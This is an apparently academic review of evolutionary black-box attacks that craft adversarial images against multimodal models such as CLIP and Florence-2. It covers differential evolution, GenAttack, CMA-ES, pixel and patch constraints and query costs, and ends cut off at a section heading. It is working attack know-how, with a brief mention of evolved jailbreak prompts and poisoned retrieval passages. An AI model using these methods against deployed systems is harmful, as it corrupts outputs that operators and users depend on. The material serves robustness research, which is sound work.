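# Evolutionary search for adversarial images against multimodal models: population methods, region constraints and query cost

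## Multimodal models, adversarial images and what an attacker can see

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it, usually while a person still recognises the original scene. The attacker adds an array of numbers, the perturbation δ, to the pixel values x, and the model receives x + δ. Most early work concerned classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. Multimodal models, which combine images and text, are also vulnerable and can fail in more ways, such as by producing a false caption or drawing a box around the wrong object.

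The usual way to find the perturbation δ is to compute how the model's error changes with each pixel, then shift every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Evolutionary search instead keeps a set of candidate perturbations, scores each one by the model's output and creates new candidates from the best. The methods available to an attacker depend largely on how much of the model they can inspect.

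### Three kinds of model

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, OpenAI's contrastive model and the best known of its kind, which was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Both embeddings have the same length, so an image can be compared with a sentence by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs, raising the similarity of each true pair and lowering that of every mismatched one. The team had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a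 standard photo collection, three times more slowly than a simple baseline that ignored word order. Matching whole captions to images was four times faster than the baseline.

Nothing in this training fixes a list of classes. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a car") and takes the caption that fits best. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

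pᵢ = exp(ρ·cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ρ·cⱼ)

Here cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and caption i, and ρ is a scale learned in training and capped at 100. Suppose ρ is 100 and a photo scores 0.28 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.18 for car. The probabilities are about 98.2%, 1.8% and nearly zero. If an attacker lowers the dog score by 0.02 to 0.26 and raises the cat score by 0.03 to 0.27, the model answers "cat" with 73% probability. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, write the scores before the softmax as ℓ(x) = ρ·U·z(x), where the rows of U are the caption embeddings and z(x) is the image embedding, all scaled to length 1. An attacker who can alter only the image can change z(x) but not U.

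A captioning model also begins with an image encoder, followed by a text decoder that generates a sentence word by word and assigns a probability to each word. *Ask, Attend, Attack* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats such a model as a function G from images to texts. Because the model doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers, a caption can be wrong to varying degrees, and an attack needs a measure of how close two sentences are in meaning.

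Unified models handle several tasks with one network. *Florence-2* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Microsoft's model of the same name, which takes an image and a short text prompt that names the task, and gives every answer as a sequence of tokens. This includes bounding boxes. The model divides the coordinate range into 1,000 bins, each with its own token, and writes a box as the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners. *CapMap-MS-TTA* (2026), a third-place entry in a challenge at the ECCV 2026 vision conference, still used Florence-2, in a version with about 231 million parameters, and switched between captioning and detection by changing the task token.

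Tasks that share one network may also share its faults. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, attack Florence-2 and two similar models on four tasks: captioning, object detection, naming the object in a region and locating a named object. They suspect that one distortion of an object's internal representation can disrupt all four. This is plausible, but an attack that disrupts one task won't necessarily disrupt the others. In their comparison, attacks tuned to a single task did well on that task and much less well across the set.

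### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker wants as much error as possible from a perturbation that stays within some limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem its standard form:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S

S is the set of allowed perturbations, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's probability p for the correct answer falls. With the common choice L = −ln p, the dog photo above has a loss of 0.02 before the attack and 1.31 after it. This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and maximises its probability under the same limit. Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) run both kinds against CLIP and three related models in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial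 Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*. For captioning, Zeng and colleagues replace the probability with a similarity score between the text G(x + δ) and a target sentence.

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and how much harder depends on the target class. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) therefore report separate figures for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one. They also point out that if any wrong answer counts as a success, a classifier with 80% accuracy needs no perturbation on the other 20% of images. That share can be much larger for multimodal models. On 10,000 ImageNet photos, Botocan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56% for CLIP and 32% for GroupViT, a related model. Including the images these models already get wrong would greatly inflate an untargeted success rate, so the rate must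 be calculated only on images the model classifies correctly.

### Three ways to measure a perturbation

A norm, which measures the size of δ as a single number, usually defines the set S. For example, a greyscale image of four pixels, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), might have the perturbation δ = (3, 0, −4, 0).

- L0 counts the pixels that change. Here it is 2. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three channels differs.
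- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(3² + 4²) = 5.
- L∞ is the largest single change, here 4.

An L0 limit lets a few pixels change by any amount, whereas an L∞ limit lets every pixel change, but only slightly. These two kinds of change can have similar L2 sizes. In a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, each scaled from 0 to 1, shifting every value by 1/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.5, and turning a single pixel from black to white gives about 1.7. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such norm perfectly measures what people notice.

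Comparing published limits takes some care. Lin and colleagues allow an L∞ change of 32/255, about an eighth of the full range, but only inside a mask, an array of ones and zeros that marks which pixels may change. Zeng and colleagues limit the average change per pixel value, which is none of the three norms and allows large changes to some pixels if others stay the same. Percentages of image area are also misleading because they depend on resolution. Botocan and colleagues change at most 16 pixels, or 0.03% of a 224 × 224 image. They contrast this with earlier one-pixel attacks on 32 × 32 images, where they say one pixel is 10.24% of the picture. The correct figure is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, so the gap between the two settings is much narrower than they suggest.

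### Levels of access

A query is one image submitted to the target model, together with the answer that comes back. Scoring 400 candidates once costs 400 queries. Gradient computations need a separate count, since they require the model's internals and do more work than a plain answer. What a query yields varies a great deal:

| Access | What comes back for one photo of a dog | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
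| White-box | The answer, all probabilities and every internal value | Through the whole model |
| Grey-box | The answer and every value inside the image encoder | Through the encoder only |
| Visible embeddings | The answer and the image's embedding | None |
| Score-based | A probability or similarity for each class, or a probability for each word of the caption | None |
| Text-only | "Dog", or "a dog lying on a sofa" | None |

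The definitions of these labels are not fully settled. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for any partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters. In work on captioning, the term has come to mean access to the image encoder, though researchers can disagree about which methods qualify. Zeng and colleagues reclassify as grey-box an earlier method that its inventors had presented as black-box, because it used the target's own encoder.

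Access to embeddings is an intermediate case. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) study models that describe infrared images. They assume an attacker who can read the embedding of each submitted image but not the model's weights or gradients. They acknowledge that a commercial service would reveal less, and present this as a setting for audits. The embedding helps a search greatly because its hundreds of numbers can shift measurably while the caption stays the same.

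Score-based access also varies, since a service may return probabilities for all classes or only for the top few. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found only one originally designed for the top-few case, although real services commonly work that way. Text-only access, which much of the literature calls decision-based, gives an attacker the least information.

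NIST justifies white-box tests as tests against the worst case. A model may withstand a text-only attack only because the attacker had too little information, so surviving one is weaker evidence of robustness than surviving a white-box test.

### PGD and its need for gradients

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry and colleagues write one step as:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

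Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss changes as one pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. The attacker moves each value by a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π moves anything outside the allowed set back to its edge. With steps of 2 and an L∞ limit of 8, a pixel that starts at 100 and always has a positive gradient goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there. In a targeted attack, the loss is computed for the chosen wrong answer, and the attacker steps in the opposite direction to lower it.

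What makes this cheap is backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the loss back through the network and delivers all 150,528 entries in one pass. It needs the weights, and it needs a usable derivative at every stage between the pixels and the loss. An attacker with scores alone could nudge each value in turn and watch the loss, but that would cost 150,529 queries for a single step. (Cheaper estimates exist, as do attacks that borrow the gradients of a substitute model.)

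A second argument for evolutionary search is that a population may escape poor local solutions that trap a single gradient path, which would help even when gradients are available. Lin and colleagues make this argument, as do Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, they found many separate maxima, nearly all with similar loss, which suggests that poor local solutions are a less serious problem than the argument assumes. They used handwritten digits and tiny photos under an L∞ limit, so the result may not carry over to multimodal models or to masks. Still, the lack of usable gradients seems to be a better reason to use evolutionary search.

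### Where gradients run out

Su and colleagues describe a changed pixel by its two coordinates and its red, green and blue values. The loss varies smoothly with the colours, but the coordinates are whole numbers, so the loss has no gradient with respect to position. Trying every combination is impractical, because a 224 × 224 image has about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ different sets of four pixels. A white-box attacker can work around this. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes how Carlini and Wagner get round the L0 count by repeatedly running an L2 attack on a restricted set of pixels until it fails. This method still uses gradients with respect to colour, so it doesn't help an attacker who has only scores.

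Rendering can also break the chain of derivatives. Hu and colleagues search over the parameters of a pattern rather than over pixels, and a program then draws the pattern and pastes it into the image. Some parameters are gates between 0 and 1, and each gate switches on a piece of the pattern when its value passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, moving a gate from 0.62 to 0.64 changes nothing in the picture, so the derivative is zero. Moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 makes a line appear at once, and a gradient method can't get a search direction from either change.

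A captioning model contains smooth quantities that a white-box attacker can differentiate, such as Florence-2's training loss, which is a sum of log-probabilities over tokens. An attacker with text-only access sees only the finished sentence, which stays the same over a range of small perturbations and then changes by a whole word.

Evolutionary search needs less information from the model because it only has to rank its candidates, which it can do using a probability, an embedding distance or the similarity of two sentences. If every candidate returns the same caption, however, the search has no basis for selecting among them. In the survey by Suya and colleagues, methods that estimate gradients from queries were better at making perturbations small, while gradient-free methods tended to do better under a fixed limit, especially L∞. The strongest gradient-free methods were efficient forms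 of random search that did not breed candidates.

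## How population search works: genetic algorithms, differential evolution and evolution strategies

Before starting a population search, the attacker chooses an encoding and a fitness function. The encoding defines how a list of numbers represents a perturbation. A direct encoding uses one number for each colour channel of each pixel, which gives 150,528 dimensions to search for a 224 × 224 colour image. Su and colleagues use a much shorter encoding, (x, y, r, g, b), for a changed pixel, so a one-pixel attack searches only five dimensions. The fitness function converts the model's answer to each candidate into a number used to rank the candidates.

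Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey from October 2026, describe the rest as a single loop. Let Pₜ be the population in generation t and F the fitness. After scoring the first population, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Select parents, with a preference for fit ones: Mₜ = S(Pₜ; F).
2. Make new candidates from them: Qₜ = V(Mₜ).
3. Score the new candidates, at one query each.
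4. Choose who survives from old and new together: Pₜ₊₁ = E(Pₜ ∪ Qₜ; F).

Step 2 can use mutation, which randomly changes a candidate, and recombination (or crossover), which mixes two or more candidates. The loop ends when a candidate fools the model or the query budget runs out. Running a population of 400 for 100 generations takes about 40,000 queries. The algorithms differ mainly in how they make new candidates and which ones they keep.

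### A genetic algorithm on pixel values

The earliest genetic algorithms bred strings of bits. A real-coded one breeds lists of ordinary numbers, such as pixel values. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, give a compact version for targeted attacks under an L∞ limit δₘₐₓ. Each starting candidate is the original image plus noise, drawn uniformly between −δₘₐₓ and δₘₐₓ for every value. The fitness is the log odds of the target class t:

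F = ln pₜ − ln Σⱼ≠ₜ pⱼ

A target probability of 10% gives a fitness of −2.2, and 1% gives −4.6. The logarithm helps early in a search, when the target is very unlikely. If the target's probability doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the probability rises by only 0.0001, but the fitness rises by 0.69.

Each generation then goes as follows:

- **Elitism.** The best candidate passes to the next generation unchanged.
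- **Selection.** The algorithm draws two parents for each child, choosing a candidate with probability proportional to exp(F/τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly this favours the best. With τ = 1, the 10% candidate is 11 times as likely to become a parent as the 1% candidate.
- **Crossover.** The child takes each pixel value from parent 1 with probability p, and otherwise from parent 2.
- **Mutation.** With a small probability ρ, a pixel value receives extra noise between −αδₘₐₓ and αδₘₐₓ.
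- **Clipping.** Any value outside the L∞ limit goes back to its edge.

The published formula for the crossover probability is p = F₁/(F₁ + F₂), which can't be right if F is the log odds. Log odds are negative whenever the target's probability is below one half, as it is for most of a search. If the parents' target probabilities are 10% and 1%, the formula would take only 32% of the pixel values from the better parent. Using the selection probabilities instead of the raw fitness gives 92%, which is presumably what was intended.

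A large population explores more in each generation but uses more queries. Alzantot and colleagues compared several sizes on 20 images and settled on six, far fewer than the 400 that Su and colleagues used. With one elite and five children, a population of six can't have much variety, so the search probably relies mostly on mutation.

### Differential evolution

Storn and Price (1995), in *Differential Evolution*, introduced a method with few settings, in which the population itself determines the size of the mutations. For each current candidate xᵢ, the parent, the algorithm picks three other members a, b and c and forms a mutant:

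v = a + s·(b − c)

The scale s is typically between 0 and 1. Crossover then builds a trial candidate u one number at a time, taking each number from the mutant with probability CR, the crossover rate, and from the parent otherwise. One randomly chosen position always comes from the mutant, so the trial can't just copy the parent. If u's fitness is at least as high as xᵢ's, u replaces xᵢ. Otherwise, the algorithm discards u.

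A common variant uses the best candidate so far as a. Botocan and colleagues use this form against CLIP and its relatives. Suppose that the best candidate is a strong red pixel, (112, 80, 250, 10, 10), and that b and c are (150, 60, 200, 30, 40) and (130, 70, 160, 30, 60). With a scale of 0.5, the step is:

| | x | y | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate a | 112 | 80 | 250 | 10 | 10 |
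| Difference b − c | 20 | −10 | 40 | 0 | −20 |
| Half the difference | 10 | −5 | 20 | 0 | −10 |
| Mutant v | 122 | 75 | 270 | 10 | 0 |
| After clipping | 122 | 75 | 255 | 10 | 0 |

The pixel moves ten columns to the right and five rows up (if rows count from the top), and red stops at its maximum of 255. Green stays at 10 because b and c have the same green value. In general, steps are long while the members are far apart and shrink as they come together, without a schedule. But once all members have the same value for a coordinate or color channel, mutation can no longer change it.

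Suppose the parent is (40, 200, 90, 90, 90) and crossover keeps its y and blue values. The trial becomes (122, 200, 255, 10, 90), which puts the pixel at a different position from both the parent's and the mutant's. If the model gives the target class 31% for the trial and 24% for the parent, the trial replaces the parent, even if the best candidate in the population is at 40%.

Attackers often change these rules. Botocan and colleagues use a scale of 0.55, which would turn the mutant above into (123, 74.5, 272, 10, −1), where one coordinate needs rounding and two colours need clipping. They set the crossover rate to 0.8 and use exponential crossover, which copies a run of neighbouring numbers from the mutant. Instead of one-to-one replacement, they pool 300 parents with 300 children and keep the best 300. This discards weak candidates sooner, but a few similar strong ones can take over the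 population more quickly.

Su and colleagues keep one-to-one replacement but leave out crossover. They credit the parent–child comparison with keeping the population diverse. Without crossover, though, all of a child's numbers come from three members other than its parent, so the comparison doesn't match similar candidates. It still slows a takeover by the best candidates. Their printed mutation formula also has a plus sign where DE has a minus. This is almost certainly a misprint, because with colours averaging 128 and a scale of 0.5, the plus sign would give an average of 256 and push most colours to their maximum.

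### CMA-ES

An evolution strategy describes the population by a probability distribution and samples new candidates from it. In CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, this is a normal distribution. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the sampling step for λ candidates as:

xₖ = m + σ·yₖ, with yₖ drawn from N(0, C)

Here m is the mean, the current centre of the search. The step size σ sets how far samples spread, and the covariance matrix C sets the shape of the cloud, including which numbers tend to change together. After scoring, the algorithm ranks the candidates and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best μ of them, usually half:

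m ← Σ wᵢ·xᵢ, where x₁ is the best, the weights fall with rank and they add up to 1

It then updates the matrix using the steps that led to the good candidates. With positive weights only, the update is:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)·C + c₁·p·pᵀ + c_μ·Σ wᵢ·yᵢ·yᵢᵀ

The learning rates c₁ and c_μ determine how quickly old information loses influence. The vector p, called the evolution path, is a sum of the mean's past moves, weighted toward the most recent ones.

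For example, a search over only the red and green values of one pixel might start with m = (100, 100), σ = 10 and no correlation. The three best samples are (120, 90), (110, 95) and (105, 100), with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The new mean is (114, 93.5). Divided by σ, the three steps are (2, −1), (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). Their weighted products give variances of 2.35 for red and 0.575 for green, and a covariance of −1.15. With c_μ = 0.2 and the path left out, the variances in C change from 1 and 1 to 1.27 and 0.915, and the covariance changes from 0 to −0.23. The next samples will therefore vary more in red, and green will tend to fall when red rises.

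The products yᵢyᵢᵀ lose the sign of a step, so they make a step and its reverse equally likely. The evolution path recovers some of this information, because moves in the same direction add up and opposite moves cancel. A second path controls σ. If the mean has travelled further than it would under random selection, the steps were too short and σ grows. If its moves have mostly cancelled, σ shrinks.

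Hansen's default since 2016 also gives negative weights to the worse half of the candidates, which narrows the sampling distribution in directions that produced poor candidates. No candidate is carried over to the next generation, not even the best one. The algorithm uses only ranks, so an attacker can supply either a probability or its logarithm and get the same result. The choice does matter in GenAttack, where selection depends on the size of the fitness values.

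The default population when searching over n numbers is 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, which is 8 for a pixel described by five numbers and 39 for all 150,528 values of an image. But the covariance matrix C for a full image has more than 11 billion distinct entries and, by Hansen's rule of thumb, would need around two billion generations to adapt, compared with about ten for the single pixel. Attackers therefore compress the perturbation, keep only the diagonal of C, or search the latent code of an image generator.

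Hansen advises against clipping candidates to the pixel limits before the update, because the clipped points no longer follow the distribution that the algorithm assumes, and σ may then grow without limit or shrink too fast. The remedy is to score the clipped image and add a penalty for its distance from the original candidate. If all candidates score the same, Hansen recommends stopping and rethinking the fitness function. This applies to captioning attacks in which the model returns the same sentence for every candidate.

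### Particle swarm optimisation

James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced particle swarm optimisation in 1995. Each candidate is a particle with a position xᵢ and a velocity vᵢ, and it keeps a record of the best position it has visited, bᵢ. The swarm shares a record g of the best position that any particle has found. In the common form, each round updates every particle by:

vᵢ ← w·vᵢ + k₁·r₁·(bᵢ − xᵢ) + k₂·r₂·(g − xᵢ)

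xᵢ ← xᵢ + vᵢ

The inertia w preserves part of the old velocity, k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the particle is pulled toward its own best position and the swarm's best, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a particle has a red value of 200 and a velocity of 10, its best red value is 220 and the swarm's best is 230. With w = 0.7, k₁ = k₂ = 1.5, r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6, the new velocity is 7 + 12 + 27 = 46, and red moves to 246.

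Particle swarm optimization fits the general loop only loosely. It neither discards particles nor produces new ones from them, and it uses fitness only to update the records of the best positions found. As in DE, the search slows when the swarm gathers in one place, because both pulls then approach zero. The survey by Dong and colleagues lists eight representative evolutionary attacks, none of which uses a particle swarm.

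### Random search and gradient estimation

The simplest alternative to population search is to draw each perturbation independently and stop when one works. A random local search keeps the best perturbation found so far, changes it at random and accepts the change if the score improves. Population search also uses the relations between several candidates, such as the difference between two members in DE or the correlations in CMA-ES.

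| Method | What carries over to the next round | What it uses from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random tries | Nothing | Whether a try succeeded |
| Random local search | One current best | Whether the new try is better |
| GenAttack | A population | The size of each score |
| Differential evolution | A population, whose spread sets the steps | Comparisons |
| CMA-ES | A mean, a step size, a covariance matrix and two paths | Ranks |
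| Particle swarm | Positions, velocities and best positions | Comparisons |
| Gradient estimation | One current image | The size of scores or of their differences |

Testing whether a population helps requires a random baseline with the same number of queries. Su and colleagues report that DE fooled three small networks on 69%, 73% and 64% of images by changing one pixel, compared with 50%, 42% and 16% for random one-pixel changes. But they describe the query budget inconsistently. They state that both methods used 80,000 evaluations, yet they also describe the random search as 100 tries per image, and their DE settings allow about 40,000 evaluations for each of nine target classes. If random search had only 100 tries, its success on two of the networks is striking, and much of DE's lead may come from extra queries.

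Botocan and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, giving evolutionary and random search 300 candidates each in each of 100 rounds. In untargeted attacks on ALIGN, a multimodal model with a convolutional image encoder, evolved 4 × 4 patches succeeded on 99% of images and random ones on 85%. Evolution helped more in targeted attacks. Changing nine scattered pixels succeeded on 64% of images with evolution, while random search stayed below 40% even with 16 pixels. This makes sense, since fewer perturbations produce a chosen class than any wrong class, so random search is less likely to find one.

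Their random baseline was also stronger than it sounds. Both teams draw starting colours from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127, so nearly a third of the values fall outside the allowed range. If the program clips these values to 0 or 255, random pixels often have at least one colour channel at its minimum or maximum.

Neither experiment compares a population with a good random local search, which would be a harder test. The strongest gradient-free attacks in the survey by Suya and colleagues were random local searches. Beating blind guessing doesn't show that breeding is the best use of the queries.

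Gradient estimation uses queries differently. It measures how the score changes near one image and then takes an ordinary gradient step. Natural evolution strategies, or NES, lie on the border between the two approaches. In the form that attackers use, the algorithm draws N random directions uₖ from a standard normal distribution, scores the image x after a step σ in each direction and computes:

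ĝ = (1/(N·σ)) · Σ F(x + σ·uₖ)·uₖ

This method looks like an evolution strategy because it samples candidates, scores them and combines the random steps with weights that favour the successful ones. The mean update in CMA-ES has the same form, with weights based on ranks. Hansen notes that CMA-ES can be derived from a natural gradient, which measures change in the distribution itself rather than in its parameters. But ĝ also estimates an ordinary gradient, that of the average fitness over the sampling distribution. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used such estimates in a 2018 attack, which Alzantot and colleagues classify as gradient estimation because it amounts to finite differences along random directions. On that view, the candidates serve only as measurements, since the attack discards them after each step and keeps one image.

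The average fitness can have a gradient where the fitness itself has none, as with the gates in the patterns of Hu and colleagues. If the threshold is 0.5 and the sampled gate values have a standard deviation of 0.05, moving their mean from 0.48 to 0.49 raises the share above the threshold from 34% to 42%, so the average fitness changes smoothly. Alzantot and colleagues write that gradient-estimating attacks, including the one by Ilyas and colleagues, can't be applied directly to models with non-differentiable input processing. That claim seems too strong for NES. It is more convincing for methods that change one pixel value by a tiny amount, because rounding can erase the change.

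### From fooling images to GenAttack

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, an early demonstration of evolution against deep image classifiers, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that people couldn't recognise but that networks classified with great confidence. The search didn't start from photographs. Its algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps the best image found so far for each class. It picks one of these images at random, mutates it and runs the result through the network. The new image then replaces the stored image for any class in which it scores higher, so on ImageNet one query tests a candidate against 1,000 classes.

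One study compared two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding stores every pixel value, which takes 196,608 numbers for a 256 × 256 colour image, and starts from random noise. The indirect encoding evolves a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Changing one connection in this network can alter the whole picture, and the resulting images tend to contain symmetry and repetition.

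On handwritten digits, both encodings produced unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence within 50 generations. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although it exceeded 99% for 45 classes. The indirect encoding reached a median of 88.1% in a quarter as many generations (5,000).

Nguyen and colleagues also made mostly unrecognisable images that were classified with 99.99% confidence by following gradients, so the finding doesn't depend on evolution. They propose that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, including vast regions far from any photograph, and can be very confident there. The evolved images did contain some features of their class, such as red stitching for a baseball. About a fifth of the images evolved against one ImageNet architecture received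 the same label from another, which suggests that some of these features were common to several networks.

The team also tried adding the evolved images to the training data as a separate class. For digits, evolution still found images with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable images made with the same encoding into the new class, so it had partly learned to detect the encoding, which is narrower protection than resistance to fooling images in general.

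Su and colleagues applied evolution to real photographs in 2017, with the tightest possible L0 limit. Their one-pixel attack evolves 400 candidates for at most 100 generations, with a scale of 0.5. In targeted attacks, the fitness is the probability the model assigns to the target class, and on CIFAR-10's small images the search stops when this passes 50%. An untargeted attack counts as successful if at least one of the nine targeted attacks on an image works.

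The success rates of 64% to 73% come from a version of CIFAR-10 released by the competition site Kaggle, which includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures. Su and colleagues didn't exclude images that the networks already misclassified, which made up 12% to 15% of that collection. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only correctly classified images, the untargeted rates were 23%, 35% and 31%. These are much better estimates of how often changing one pixel fools a network, though still surprisingly high. The targeted rates were between 4% and 6%, but those searches had a smaller budget of 300 candidates and 50 generations.

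On ImageNet photos resized to 227 × 227, the attack fooled an older network, AlexNet, 16% of the time. The search used the probability of the true class as its fitness and tried to lower it. The winning wrong class had an average probability of 23%, so the attack mostly destroyed the network's confidence in the true class without producing high confidence in another. Su and colleagues kept the same budget although the image had about 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have done better.

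GenAttack (2018) returned to changing every pixel slightly, this time for targeted attacks. With a population of six, it succeeded on all 1,000 handwritten digits and on 96.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and successful attacks took a median of 996 and 804 queries respectively. Against Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the plain algorithm succeeded on all 100 test photos but needed a median of 97,493 queries. Two changes reduced the median to 11,081. The attack evolved coarse noise and enlarged it to full size, so each number affected several neighbouring pixels, and it gradually lowered the mutation rate and range whenever progress stalled. As with the fooling images, searching over fewer numbers appears to have helped a great deal, but the published comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

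Alzantot and colleagues emphasise that GenAttack used 237 times fewer queries than ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time. The comparison with NES, the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, is more informative. At the same L∞ limit, NES used a median of 14,737 queries, and GenAttack used about 25% fewer. NES also estimates gradients, so a gradient-estimating method can achieve most of the reduction relative to ZOO.

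GenAttack had a clearer advantage over ZOO when the model processed its input in a non-differentiable way. If the model first reduced the image's colour depth, GenAttack succeeded on 95% of ImageNet photos and ZOO on 8%. With JPEG compression the figures were 89% and 0%, although GenAttack had a limit three times as large there. Random processing was harder to attack, because the same candidate gets a different score each time and one that scores well by chance can become the elite. To reduce this noise, Alzantot and colleagues averaged each candidate's score over 32 queries. They reached 70% success on CIFAR-10, with a median of about 188,000 queries.

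### The field in October 2026

Dong and colleagues describe a shift from attacks that use scores to attacks that need only the predicted label. SparseEvo evolves a mask to find the smallest one that still produces the wrong label. EvoIBA uses a diagonal version of CMA-ES to search near the boundary between two labels. Because neither attack can use a probability as its fitness, both use the size of a successful perturbation instead.

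Three of the eight attacks in their table evolve something other than pixels: prompts that bypass a language model's safety training, passages planted in the documents that a model retrieves, and malware that escapes detection. The image attacks all appear under predictive models, the category for systems such as classifiers, while the two examples against generative models evolve text. Evolving images to attack multimodal models is thus a small branch of a field that began with images.

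The survey also lists what a fair evaluation should report: the unit used to measure search effort, the total budget, the stopping rule and the number of independent runs, with medians and a measure of spread. Repeated runs matter because every algorithm here depends on random draws, so two searches on the same photo can end differently. Dong and colleagues also see promise in hybrids, which use gradients, where available, to improve individual candidates and the population to preserve alternatives.

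## Region constraints: scattered pixels, lines and patches

A region constraint limits the part of an image that an attacker may change. It leaves fewer perturbations to search, but it may also exclude the ones that work. In the standard form of the attack problem, the constraint is a choice of the allowed set S, which Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, write as:

C(M, ε) = {δ : (1 − M) ⊙ δ = 0 and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}

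Here M is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The first condition keeps δ at zero outside the mask, and the second limits the change to each value inside it. An L0 limit instead caps the number of ones in M and lets the attacker choose their positions.

Attacks combine these limits in different ways. XSPA, a gradient-based attack on CLIP-style encoders, changes only the 1,532 pixels in a fixed X-shaped mask, and each value can change by up to a quarter of the full range. Botocan and colleagues let up to 16 pixels take any colour, and vary the rule for where those pixels can be. Lin and colleagues let every pixel in an object's box change, and their attack grew much stronger as they raised the limit on each value from 4/255 to 32/255.

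The choice between a fixed mask and a limit on the number of pixels affects which search methods work. With a fixed mask, the average of two allowed perturbations is also allowed, and PGD only has to set the update to zero outside the mask. With a pixel limit, the average usually changes too many pixels. For example, under a one-pixel limit, if one perturbation changes pixel A and another changes pixel B, their average changes both and is not allowed. *Sparse-RS* (2020), which introduced a random-search attack for few-pixel limits, describes such constraints as hard to handle even for white-box attacks with gradients.

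### How the encoding sets the size of the search

DE avoids the averaging problem by storing positions as numbers. If two candidates each change one pixel, in columns 20 and 180 of the same row, averaging their encodings gives one pixel in column 100, so the limit on changed pixels still holds. But the new position may be unrelated to either of the old ones, so the search has to test it from scratch.

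At five numbers per changed pixel, N scattered pixels need 5N. If the pixels must form a given shape, one position fixes them all and the encoding needs only 2 + 3N. For a 224 × 224 image, the options compare as follows:

| What may change | What the search chooses | Numbers per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | All colour values | 150,528 |
| 16 scattered pixels | 16 positions and 16 colours | 80 |
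| A row, column, diagonal or patch of 16 pixels | One position and 16 colours | 50 |
| 16 pixels fixed in advance | 16 colours | 48 |
| A rectangle filled from another photo | Two corners | 4 |

Fixing the shape simplifies the search more than the drop from 80 to 50 parameters suggests. A 4 × 4 patch has 48,841 possible positions, while 16 scattered pixels have about 7.7 × 10⁶¹. The scattered encoding is also redundant, because listing the same 16 pixels in a different order gives a different candidate. DE subtracts the third pixel of one candidate from the third pixel of another, even if the two pixels have unrelated effects on the model.

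The crossover rule of Botocan and colleagues adds to this difficulty. As printed, it copies a run of numbers, four on average with their settings, from the parent into the mutant. A new candidate for 16 scattered pixels therefore takes about 76 of its 80 numbers from the mutant. Early in the search, the mutation typically shifts each coordinate by around 50 pixels, so nearly all 16 pixels jump at once, whereas the pixels of a patch stay together when it jumps.

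Some attacks use other encodings. Zeng and colleagues use attention weights to widen or narrow the search range at each pixel, and others evolve the parameters of a curved grid.

### Scattered pixels and shapes on six models

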